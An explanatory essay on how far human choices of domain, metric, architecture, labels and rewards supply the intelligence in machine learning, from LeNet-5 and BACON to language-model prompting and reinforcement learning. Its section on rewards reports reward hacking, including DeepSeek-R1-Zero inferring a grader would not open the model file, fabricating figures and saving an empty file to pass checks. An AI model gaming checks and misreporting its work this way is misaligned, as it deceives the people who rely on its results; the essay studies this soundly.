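# How much human design still supplies the intelligence in machine learning

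## What people supply and what the machine learns

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older programs did. People also decide what a system takes in, what it may output and which situations it has to handle (the domain definition). They choose the number that measures its success (the performance metric) and the fixed form of the model, such as its layers and connections (the architecture). In many systems they also give each training example its correct answer (the label). How much of the finished system's intelligence comes from these choices, and how much from training, is disputed.

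### A classifier of handwritten digits

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a program that identifies handwritten digits in images. Banks used it to read millions of cheques a month. LeNet-5 is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights and add up the results. People had settled the following before the first training run:

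- The network would see one isolated character at a time and choose among ten digits. Other software had the job of finding the digits on a cheque and cutting them apart.
- Every digit would arrive at the same size and in the same place, scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in a larger field.
- The examples would come from two collections of the US standards institute NIST, one by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST had meant the employees' neater digits for training and the students' for testing. The team mixed the two and split the student writers, 250 to each side. This gave 60,000 training images, each with its correct digit attached.
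- The network would have seven layers. Each unit in the first would look at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and whole planes of units would share one set of weights, so that a stroke detector that works in one corner works everywhere. (This makes it a convolutional network.) A hand-made table fixed which planes in the third layer drew on which planes in the second.
- For each digit there would be a target pattern of 84 values, which the designers drew by hand as a small stylised picture of the character.
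- Training would push down a penalty for the distance between the network's response and the right target pattern. It would make twenty passes through the examples, in steps that shrank on a preset schedule.

Some of the choices were nearly accidental. According to *Cold Case* (2019), the test set originally held 60,000 images too, but the team used only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow at the time. The other 50,000 were later lost, and the paper reconstructs them.

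Training then set about 60,000 numbers in LeNet-5, and the trained network misread 0.95% of the test digits. The network also learned its own "feature extractor". Designers of earlier systems had written theirs by hand, as a program that reduced each image to a few informative measurements, and they had to write a new one for each new problem.

### The training formula

LeCun and colleagues describe learning, in the simplest setting, as a search for the parameter values that give the lowest average loss over the labelled examples. A parameter is a number inside the model that training sets, and the loss is a number that measures how far an output falls from the desired one. In standard notation:

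$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad x_i \in X,\; y_i \in Y$$

| Symbol | What it stands for | In LeNet-5 | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$, $Y$ | domain definition | centred images; ten digits | people |
| $L$ | performance metric, as used in training | penalty for distance from the target pattern | people |
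| $f$, $\Theta$ | architecture, and the parameter values it allows | seven layers and their connections | people |
| $y_i$ | labels | the digit attached to image $x_i$ | people |
| $\hat{\theta}$ | learned parameters | about 60,000 weights | training |

The usual search method is gradient descent. The program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The step size, the number of passes through the data and the number of layers are hyperparameters, which are settings that a person or another program fixes outside the training run.

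The choice of $L$ also matters. The bank cares about the share of misread digits, but that share changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. $L$ is therefore a substitute for the real goal, and training can lower it without achieving that goal. LeCun and colleagues point out that if training can also change the target patterns, their simplest loss gives a perfect score to a network that ignores its input.

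Under the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's well-known definition, quoted in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience E if its performance at some class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. In the University of Washington's *Example*, T is recognising handwritten words in images, P is the percentage of words classified correctly and E is a database of words with given classifications. People supply all three here, but the definition does not require that. It also leaves out the architecture, so whether a program counts as learning does not depend on who or what designed it.

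*A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) describes learning as representation plus evaluation plus optimisation. Representation, which corresponds to $f$ and $\Theta$, is the formal language in which the model has to be written, and it determines which models the learner can reach. Evaluation corresponds to $L$, and optimisation to the "arg min", the search. The machine does only the search, and a person usually picks the search method. This formula leaves out the task and the labels, but Domingos's account of practice includes them. He says newcomers are surprised by how little of a project's time goes on learning. Most of it goes on gathering and cleaning data and on designing features, the measured properties that describe each example. Domingos also remarks that there is no sharp frontier between designing a learner and learning a classifier, since a given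 piece of knowledge can be built into the learner or learned from data. LeNet-5, for example, learned stroke detectors of a kind that people had previously designed by hand.

### Why data alone do not settle the answer

*The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (Nautilus, 2016) includes a puzzle with three rows of numbers. In the first row, 1 and 4 give 5. In the second, 2 and 5 give 12, and in the third, 3 and 6 give 21. The task is to work out what 8 and 11 give.

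One rule multiplies the first number by one more than the second: 1 × 5, 2 × 6, 3 × 7, and so 8 × 12 = 96. Another adds both numbers to the previous row's answer: 0 + 1 + 4, then 5 + 2 + 5, then 12 + 3 + 6, and so 21 + 8 + 11 = 40. Both fit every row. A third rule in the article multiplies the two numbers, adds one fifth of the sum of the previous answer and three, and rounds to the nearest whole number. It also fits every row, and it gives 93. More rows would rule out some candidates but leave infinitely many others. The second and third rules are also available only to a solver who counts the previous answer as part of the input, and that decision about the domain can't be derived from the rows.

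A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one of these rules over others that fit the same data. Some biases can be much more useful than others. LeCun and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the same digit images, with 300 units in a single middle layer and without the patches and shared weights. It misread 4.7% of digits, about five times as many as LeNet-5.

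The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalize this point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Any prediction rule makes one definite prediction each morning, and the oatmeal can turn out either way, so each pattern of hits and misses matches exactly one history. The rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in each of three, two in each of another three, and three in the last. Its average error across the eight histories is one half, whether it expects more of the same or the reverse.

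The average counts all eight histories as equally likely, and critics have attacked the theorems on this point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that under such a uniform distribution the past carries no information about the future, so it is unsurprising that nothing can be learned. Wolpert (2020) replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool, not a belief about reality. The mathematics shows that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is given, and knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to identify which algorithm is aligned with them.

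Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that doesn't assume a uniform distribution. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This is enough to show that inductive bias is unavoidable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes different points at which the bias can enter. A Bayesian statistician states it at the start, as probabilities over the possible rules, while a frequentist introduces it along the way, by choosing which hypotheses to test.

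None of this implies that a person must supply a new bias for every task, although people often cite the theorems as if it did. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data from very different fields are simple in the same sense, in that short programs can reproduce much of them, and that neural networks happen to favour the same kind of simplicity. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to small convolutional networks. The networks predicted well, even though the "images" had no spatial structure to exploit. Untrained language models, with random parameters, already produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones.

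Goldblum and colleagues also argue against the idea that a human expert has to pick the model. Suppose a program chooses among 100 million candidates by testing each on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate a more than 99% probability that the winner's error on new data will exceed its error on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. This bound holds even if every candidate is poor, and somebody still has to provide the candidates and label the examples. Wolpert would add that choosing by held-out results is itself a bias, one that nearly every scientist shares and nobody has managed to state formally. Still, Goldblum and colleagues seem right that people can build in a bias once and use it for a great many tasks.

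### Pretraining, language models and reinforcement learning

Most current systems depend on pretraining, which is training on a large body of raw data before anyone sets a particular task. The model usually learns by predicting hidden or next parts of the data. The training formula still applies, but $y_i$ is now the hidden or next part, so no annotator has to supply it. People wrote the text, though rarely with this use in mind.

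A language model is a network pretrained on text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from a context, adds that token to the context and repeats the process. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats it like any other learned mapping from inputs to outputs, to which the classical results on generalisation, including the no-free-lunch theorem, still apply.

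In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of from given answers. The model produces an output and receives a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may be based on people's judgments of which answers are better, or it may be a verifiable reward, computed by an automatic check such as a unit test or a proof checker. In either case, the reward replaces $L$ and $y_i$ is no longer in the formula, but someone still has to decide what earns a reward.

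### Three questions about human input

People who argue about human input often treat three questions as one: who made the system, who must step in when the task changes, and who deserves credit for a given answer.

People are responsible for a large part of any present machine learning system. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists seventeen human contributions to a language model, from the number of layers to the prompt (the user's written request), and only one by the machine, the adjustment of parameters. The list is useful, but it is a poor measure of how much people and the machine each contribute, because the machine's single item covers 175 billion numbers in the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

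Systems differ widely in what people must do when the task changes. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) describes narrow AI as generally needing human reprogramming or reconfiguration after even a small change of context. LeNet-5 fits this description because it would need new labels and another round of training to read letters. A user can switch a language model from translating to summarising by typing a different sentence. Goertzel still counted the language models of 2023 as closed in scope, confined to tasks with examples on the internet, though he granted that this scope is broad compared with any one person's mind.

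Credit for a model's answers has to be judged one answer at a time. Roitblat discusses a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could also consult a language model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat concludes that the prompt writer supplied the difference in intelligence. The prompt writer's work may well explain the gap between two uses of the same model, but it does not settle who gets credit for the diagnoses themselves, because the prompt could not produce them without the model.

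Roitblat makes the disputed claim that a system which depends on people for inputs like these cannot have generality, the ability to handle new kinds of problem without redesign by people. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a different version of the claim, in which the test of generality is how a system copes with situations that neither it nor its developers had met before.

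## Defining the domain

People, rather than LeNet-5, worked out that reading a cheque could be reduced to telling ten digits apart, and they arranged for every input to be one centred character. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, analysed this kind of preparation in 1973, and critics of AI still use his terms.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of these features:

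- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can carry it out.
- A "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
- The space also covers the legal moves from one state to another, and any other moves the solver might consider.
- Anything the solver can learn about the problem fits into such a space.
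- If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, but these are far from enough to test whether a design is right. Nobody can list in advance everything the architect might build with (Simon includes ice and camel hides). Plans and models also predict the real building imperfectly, and the frequent leaks in Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs are presumably an example.

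The architect makes progress by dividing the problem. He or she splits the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. For the heating, the architect remembers or looks up what the system has to achieve, which is 70 degrees Fahrenheit indoors when it may be five below zero outside and the walls lose heat at a certain rate. The architect can then calculate the rest. But a choice that suits the heating can spoil something settled earlier, and the architect may not notice. The order of the decisions also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the façade ends up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

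Simon thought that nearly all real problems start out ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. In the house example, the architect does the preparing by drawing on memory and reference books, and Simon saw no reason why a program with a large store of knowledge could not do the same. He concluded that no real boundary separates the two kinds of problem and that AI needs no new kind of process to solve ill-structured ones. Roitblat borrows Simon's definition but argues that when AI has dealt with an ill-structured problem, a person has usually simplified it first, and a solution to the simplified problem may not solve the original.

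Simon knew of the complaint that the "real" problem solving happens before the program starts. He and Allen Newell had already answered that, if this were so, only the first of a series of tasks from the same environment would be a problem for anyone, because the later ones would come with their structure in place. Their answer seems right, since someone who knows the rules of chess still has to find the moves. But it doesn't show that the solver could have supplied the structure, and Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into supplying it.

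In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat distinguishes path problems, which come with a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted operations, from insight problems, which come with none of these and require the solver to find a useful way of representing them. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try one arrangement after another, but even the full board has over 12 million. Or the solver could notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same argument works on much larger boards.

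Roitblat says that current models can switch between these approaches only if designers have built in both, and can report an insight only if people have already published it. The second claim is out of date, because AI systems have now proved conjectures that people had stated but not proved. As for switching, Simon pointed out in 1973 that some theorem-proving programs could already reason by analogy, or reason about a logical system from outside it.

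### Chess as a tree of moves

Douglas Hofstadter and others once expected that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Programmers managed it by treating the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each reply is a further branch. No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position, for example by counting the pieces. It then works back to the root on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for it:

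$$V(s) = \begin{cases} e(s) & \text{at the depth limit} \\ \max_m V(s_m) & \text{if the program is to move} \\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $e$ is the evaluation function and $s_m$ is the position that move $m$ leads to. If one move could lose a knight and another could lose at most a pawn, the program chooses the second.

In older game-playing programs, people supplied the representation of the board, the rules and the evaluation function. Later self-play programs learned to evaluate positions, but people still gave them the rules. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that programmers kept chess knowledge to a minimum because this allowed a deeper search, up to 20 half-moves ahead in the middle of a game. When asked how far ahead he looked, the grandmaster Capablanca said one move, the right one. Heeffer concludes that computer chess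 explains little about how people play.

Even chess did not fully meet Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no program can compute it in practice, so programmers substitute an approximate game in which winning means getting the highest evaluation. A program can play this approximate game perfectly and still lose at chess. Each unexpected reply also changes the problem, which led Simon to call chess well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. Programs played chess weakly in 1973, but deeper search and better evaluation later brought the approximation close enough to the real game for programs to beat the world champion, and nobody had to change what counts as winning. People make many other problems tractable by changing what counts as a solution.

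### A solver for Bongard problems

In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard designed 100 picture puzzles as a test of pattern recognition. Each has six pictures on the left that follow one rule and six on the right that follow another, usually the opposite. The solver has to state both rules, such as "triangles on the left, quadrilaterals on the right". Nobody tells the solver which properties of the pictures matter, and every puzzle is different.

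Kharagorgiev (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, tried a fairly ordinary convolutional network on these puzzles and recorded the steps that made this possible:

1. The solver no longer had to state a rule. It saw five pictures from each side and had to say which of the remaining two belonged on the left and which on the right.
2. A few hundred puzzle pictures were too few for training. Kharagorgiev wrote a program that drew a million new ones, each with a single shape from one of 24 classes, in a random position, size and orientation.
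3. The network trained on naming the shape in these drawings, and reached about 85% accuracy. It did not train on the puzzles at all.
4. Kharagorgiev took 1,050 pattern detectors from the trained network and reduced each one's response to a single bit, which was 1 if the detector responded strongly anywhere in the picture and 0 if it did not.
5. A simple search went through the 1,050 bits, looking for one with the same value in all five left-hand pictures and the opposite value in all five right-hand ones.
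6. The program used the knowledge that the two remaining pictures came from opposite sides. It rejected any bit that had the same value in both, and answered with the first bit that passed.

The network's remaining task was to form the detectors. This was not trivial, and Bongard had written that the point of learning is to find a good set of features, after which the rule follows more or less automatically. But the choice of 24 shapes influenced what the detectors would respond to, and reducing each response to one bit discarded most of the information about where a shape was and how many there were. Puzzles about position or number would probably have been unsolvable for that reason alone.

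The program answered 47 of 232 puzzles and got 41 right. Guessing would get about half right, because there are only two ways to assign two pictures to opposite sides. With so many bits, some can also separate the pictures by luck. If the bits were random, about two of the 1,050 would separate the ten pictures. In one puzzle, two bits passed every check and both gave the wrong answer. Still, 41 out of 47 is far better than chance, so the detectors had picked up something useful about shapes. But the program used them only to sort pictures, and Kharagorgiev acknowledges that putting the rule into words, which people find fairly easy, remained to be done.

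Other solvers depended on human design in different ways. Harry Foundalis's Phaeaco (2006) solved 15 puzzles with hand-built detectors, and Kharagorgiev judged that solving more would have taken much more engineering. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) designed a formal language for describing pictures, and their program searched for rules written in it. *Bongard-LOGO* (2020) introduced a large set of computer-generated puzzles, on which the best deep-learning methods of the time did substantially worse than people. It attributes part of the difficulty to context, since the same shape may need a different interpretation in another puzzle. This is a problem for any solver whose list of features is fixed before it sees the puzzle.

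### BACON, AM and the choice of data

Critics had made a similar objection to programs that seemed to make scientific discoveries. The best known was BACON, which Simon and several colleagues developed from the late 1970s. One of its successes was Kepler's third law. If $D$ is a planet's average distance from the Sun and $P$ is the time it takes to go round, then $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet. The first version of BACON received the distances and periods of three invented planets:

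| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON's rules had it try the ratio of two quantities when they rose together, and their product when one rose as the other fell. $D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program formed $D/P$. That ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplied it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. Because $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, it then multiplied those two terms to get $D^3/P^2$, which is constant, and the search stopped. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that a later version with a few rules of this kind also recovered forms of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law.

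BACON's developers admitted that they had contrived the three planets to fit the law exactly, and BACON.3 used realistic figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. Realistic figures did not answer the objection of Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), which concerns how the relevant data are chosen. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of reading them, whereas whoever gives a program one column for distance and one for period has already decided which quantities might be related. In a passage quoted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, the three critics accuse BACON's developers of unintended hindsight and describe the program's world as one of "hand-picked, pre-structured data". They also reject the defence that a separate module could supply the representations later, because they think perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle.

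Heeffer checked the data against the historical record. For the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a light ray before and after it enters a new medium, BACON.4 received the sines of the angles. The law says that the ratio of the sines is constant, so this gave away most of the answer. For centuries the main authority on refraction had been a set of tables by Ptolemy, and Heeffer found that they fit a different law perfectly. For light passing from air into water the formula is

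$$r = \frac{33i - i^2}{4}$$

where $i$ is the incoming angle in tens of degrees and $r$ is the refracted angle in degrees. An incoming angle of 30 degrees gives 22.5, exactly as in the table. The formula is wrong as physics. Ptolemy's figures seem to come partly from an arithmetical rule, in which each increase is half a degree smaller than the last. A program that looked for patterns in the historical tables could therefore have found a perfect fit and missed the law.

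*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) offers a reasonable defence of BACON, which is that no single activity deserves the name "scientific discovery". Scientists design experiments, invent instruments, gather data, look for regularities and test theories, and BACON was a model of looking for regularities. Some real discoveries, such as Balmer's formula for the spectrum of hydrogen, were largely of this kind. But this defence makes the achievement smaller, because Simon and his colleagues guessed in a later book, which Heeffer quotes, that finding laws in data might take up only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time.

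AM, a program Douglas Lenat presented in 1976, started with mathematical concepts rather than a table of data. It produced new concepts, guided by a large number of handwritten rules of thumb about what was worth exploring and which results were interesting. Lenat and Brown later explained its success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM represented each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made small changes to it. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful concept. When Lenat applied the same method to the rules of thumb, the changes mostly produced useless rules, because Lisp is not closely related to such rules. A good part of AM's apparent inventiveness therefore came from the choice of notation. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians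 had followed.

### The limits of a driverless car

The company that develops a driverless car's driving system sets and writes down the conditions in which the system is designed to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. These may include particular areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A regulator may then hold the company to these limits. California, for instance, requires the company to describe the domain when it applies for a permit.

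Depending on the design, a system at the edge of its domain may ask a human driver to take over. A car without a driver has to bring itself to a reasonably safe state, typically by pulling over and stopping. In either case, the system or its operators have to recognise that the edge is near, which can be difficult when the limit is "heavy rain" rather than a line on a map.

Simon explained why such limits are useful. A robot's internal picture of the world leaves out most of the detail and predicts the effects of the robot's actions only roughly, so the robot has to keep correcting the picture. A driverless car does this constantly inside its domain, and it handles many situations that nobody listed beforehand. In 2026 driverless taxis still work within service areas that their operators choose. People decide whether to expand to another city, or to snow, after further testing.

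### Stating the task in words

A language model also has a fixed domain, since it takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. But many tasks fit inside that domain, because a request for a translation followed by the translation is a piece of text, and so is a legal question followed by an answer. Developers define the domain once, and users then define each task when they use the model.

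Simon's 1973 article mentions an early form of this, a program he built with John Hayes that read the instructions for a puzzle in English and turned them into input for a problem-solving program. It worked for relatively simple cases. A language model accepts instructions on almost any subject and needs no separate program to translate them.

The user can also define a task by example, which researchers call in-context learning. In ordinary training, labelled examples change the model's parameters. In in-context learning, they are part of the input, and the parameters $\theta$ stay as they were:

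$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_\theta\big(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x\big)$$

In words, the model gives the answer $y$ that it rates most probable after $k$ worked examples and a new question $x$, though in practice it often picks at random among the likelier answers. If the prompt pairs the French word "cheval" with "horse" and "chien" with "dog", and ends with "chat", the likely continuation is "cat". If the prompt instead pairs "cheval" with 6 and "chien" with 5, the likely continuation after "chat" is 4, the number of letters. Nobody retrained the model between the two prompts or built a letter-counting mode into it. The ability presumably comes from pretraining, because text is full of lists and repeated patterns, and a model that picks up the pattern in the text it is reading predicts the next token better.

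Examples in a prompt, like the rows of numbers in the earlier puzzle, can fit more than one rule. The answers 6, 5 and 4 fit both "count the letters" and "count down by one", and the model's answer for the next word would show which rule it had followed. The user of a language model can specify the rule by adding "count the letters" to the prompt, but LeNet-5 had no input for such an instruction.

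Roitblat objects that people have still chosen the representation, because these models turn every problem into one of learning patterns in language. That is true, but this choice is much less restrictive than the earlier ones. A language model's domain includes putting a rule into words, the step Kharagorgiev had to leave out, whether or not a given model does it well.

### Who does the adapting

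Another reply is that people still adapt the system to each task, now by writing prompts. Kriuk (2026) builds a four-level scale on this idea in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published monograph. Narrow systems leave many hyperparameters for people to set. Automated systems tune those hyperparameters with methods that have settings of their own. Adaptive systems would leave none for people to set, though Kriuk accepts that no such system exists yet. General systems would also form their own goals.

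Kriuk grants that the range of tasks large models cover is a triumph. But someone still has to choose the prompt template, the documents that the model retrieves and the learning rate for further training. Kriuk counts each of these as choosing a hyperparameter, and concludes that "the human has been moved, not removed." A model also does not change its own structure to suit the problem. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters does not become a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) when one would do better.

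This definition usefully makes narrowness countable, but it gives very different decisions equal weight. By Kriuk's own estimate, a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions, and specialists spend much of their working lives on them. Typing "summarise this letter" also counts as one decision, though nearly anyone can make it.

Prompts also do two jobs. They say what the user wants, which a human expert would need to hear too, and they make up for the model's weaknesses with wording, layout or examples that a competent person wouldn't need. The second job is a better candidate for human intelligence hidden inside the machine. It seems a mistake to count a plain statement of the goal.

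The carefully refined prompt in Goh and colleagues' 2024 experiment on medical diagnosis looks like a case of coaxing. According to Roitblat, it was a zero-shot prompt, with no worked examples, so any improvement had to come from the instructions. If better instructions raised the score, the model of the time depended on guidance that a medical colleague would not have needed. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the wording, though, because the physicians who consulted a model also used their own judgment about its answers. A cleaner test would give one model the same cases under several prompts. Researchers would have to repeat it with each new generation of models, because a result from 2024 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

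Simon and Newell's argument also applies here. Researchers can refine a prompt once and reuse it for every later patient, but each patient still needs a diagnosis.

Even the shortest prompt comes from someone who has noticed a problem and decided it is worth solving. TechTalks' *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* reviews a book in which Roitblat argues that a truly general intelligence would have to define and structure its own problems. A model can follow almost any instruction and still fall short of that standard, so some newer tests do not tell the system what the goal is.

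## Choosing the performance metric

After deciding what a system must handle, people still have to choose how to score it. The goal is what people want from the system, such as cheques credited with the right amount. The training score, such as LeNet-5's penalty, is only a substitute for that goal, and so is the test score that developers report afterwards, such as the share of digits misread. Three of the seventeen entries on Roitblat's list of human contributions concern scoring: the measures of progress in training, the human feedback, and the rules for turning that feedback into changes to the model.

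### Two programs for finding an illness

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One program labels every patient healthy. Another finds 9 of the 10 ill patients but also wrongly labels 50 healthy patients as ill.

| | Always says "healthy" | Finds 9 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1 | 1,000 | 150 |

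The program that never finds anyone is more accurate, but its total cost is more than six times as high. If a miss costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the total is $10c$ for that program and $c + 50$ for the other, so it is the worse choice whenever $c$ is above 50/9, or about 5.6.

The patients' records don't determine $c$. They show who was ill, but the harm of a miss depends on how well early treatment works, how unpleasant the follow-up test is and how much weight people give to each. More records would give better estimates of the misses and false alarms but wouldn't determine $c$ either. A program could try to infer $c$ from doctors' past decisions, but someone would still have to choose those decisions as the standard.

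### Rewards and loopholes

In reinforcement learning, the designer has to express the goal as a score. The simplest reward gives one point for finishing the task and nothing otherwise. But an untrained system may never finish, and if every attempt earns zero, the scores give training no basis for improving the system. Designers therefore often add points for partial progress, and each addition is a guess about what counts as progress. Training raises the score in any way that works, including ways the designer did not foresee. When a system earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

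*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a task to build a small machine-learning model in five steps, from preparing the data to evaluating the result. A script then checked that a report contained three performance figures and that a file for the trained model existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from 2025, read the script and inferred that it would never open the model file. It made up plausible figures, saved an empty file and passed every check. In its written reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A hidden grader detected the fabrication by recomputing the results.

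Thaman gave 13 models tasks of this kind, all of which could be solved honestly. The rate of exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but afterwards learned mainly from examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Each model did only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the lowest rates are based on very few runs. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, similarly found that on hard coding problems nearly every model tested tried to get hold of the answer instead of working it out.

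People can close loopholes. In Thaman's tests, simple changes such as removing a folder of grading data cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. But these fixes are more human work on the metric, and often nobody knows they are needed until a system has found the loophole.

### Rewards learned from preferences

For many goals, such as a helpful answer, nobody can write a good formula. Developers can instead train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training typically fits the scores to people's choices through this formula:

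$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If answer $a$ scores one point more than answer $b$, the formula predicts that people will choose $a$ about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without anyone reading them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe this as transferring human judgments into a reusable evaluator. They rank training methods by how much people still have to do while the model learns, and note that this ranking does not measure how much human knowledge the system already contains.

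People still choose whose preferences count and which answers to compare. They also have to decide when to stop training, because a reward model only approximates those preferences, and a model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that as training against a learned "helpfulness" reward went on, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. The company used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final DeepSeek-R1 model's second round of reinforcement learning.

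### Rewards and grades from language models

Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards as program code. GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a short description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand. It proposed several reward programs, Eureka trained a controller with each, and GPT-4 revised the best one based on the results. These rewards worked better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also used the language model to set how much the simulation's physics varied, so that the controllers would work on real robots.

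In Eureka, GPT-4 took over the skilled job of writing reward programs, which is difficult because they must turn a goal into useful points for partial progress. But Eureka could pick the best program only because people had supplied a separate measure of success for each task. Automated research systems generally need such a measure too.

A language model can also act as a "judge", comparing or scoring answers according to a rubric that developers write. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 this way to produce the comparisons behind its helpfulness reward. The model compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, because judges can be biased towards whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar, because judges can also be biased towards longer answers. This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek instructed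 the judge to write its own answer first, and defined "helpful", "relevant" and "concise" for it. The remaining human choice lies in these definitions, and a company that valued thoroughness over brevity would have written different ones.

Some methods need neither a judge nor a stored answer. One such method rewards an answer for agreeing with most of the model's other answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit and more prone to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. If a model usually makes the same mistake, rewarding agreement reinforces that mistake.

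### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case in which automatic checks replaced worked solutions. Developers had usually shown a pretrained model many worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It collected 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Training then repeated the following steps:

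1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A template told it to write out its reasoning first and then a final answer, each between its own markers.
2. A program rewarded correct final answers, and gave a separate reward for using the markers properly. It compared maths answers with a stored solution and ran code against tests. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning.
3. Training compared each answer with the other answers to the same question, and made the better ones more likely.

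The comparison in the third step uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

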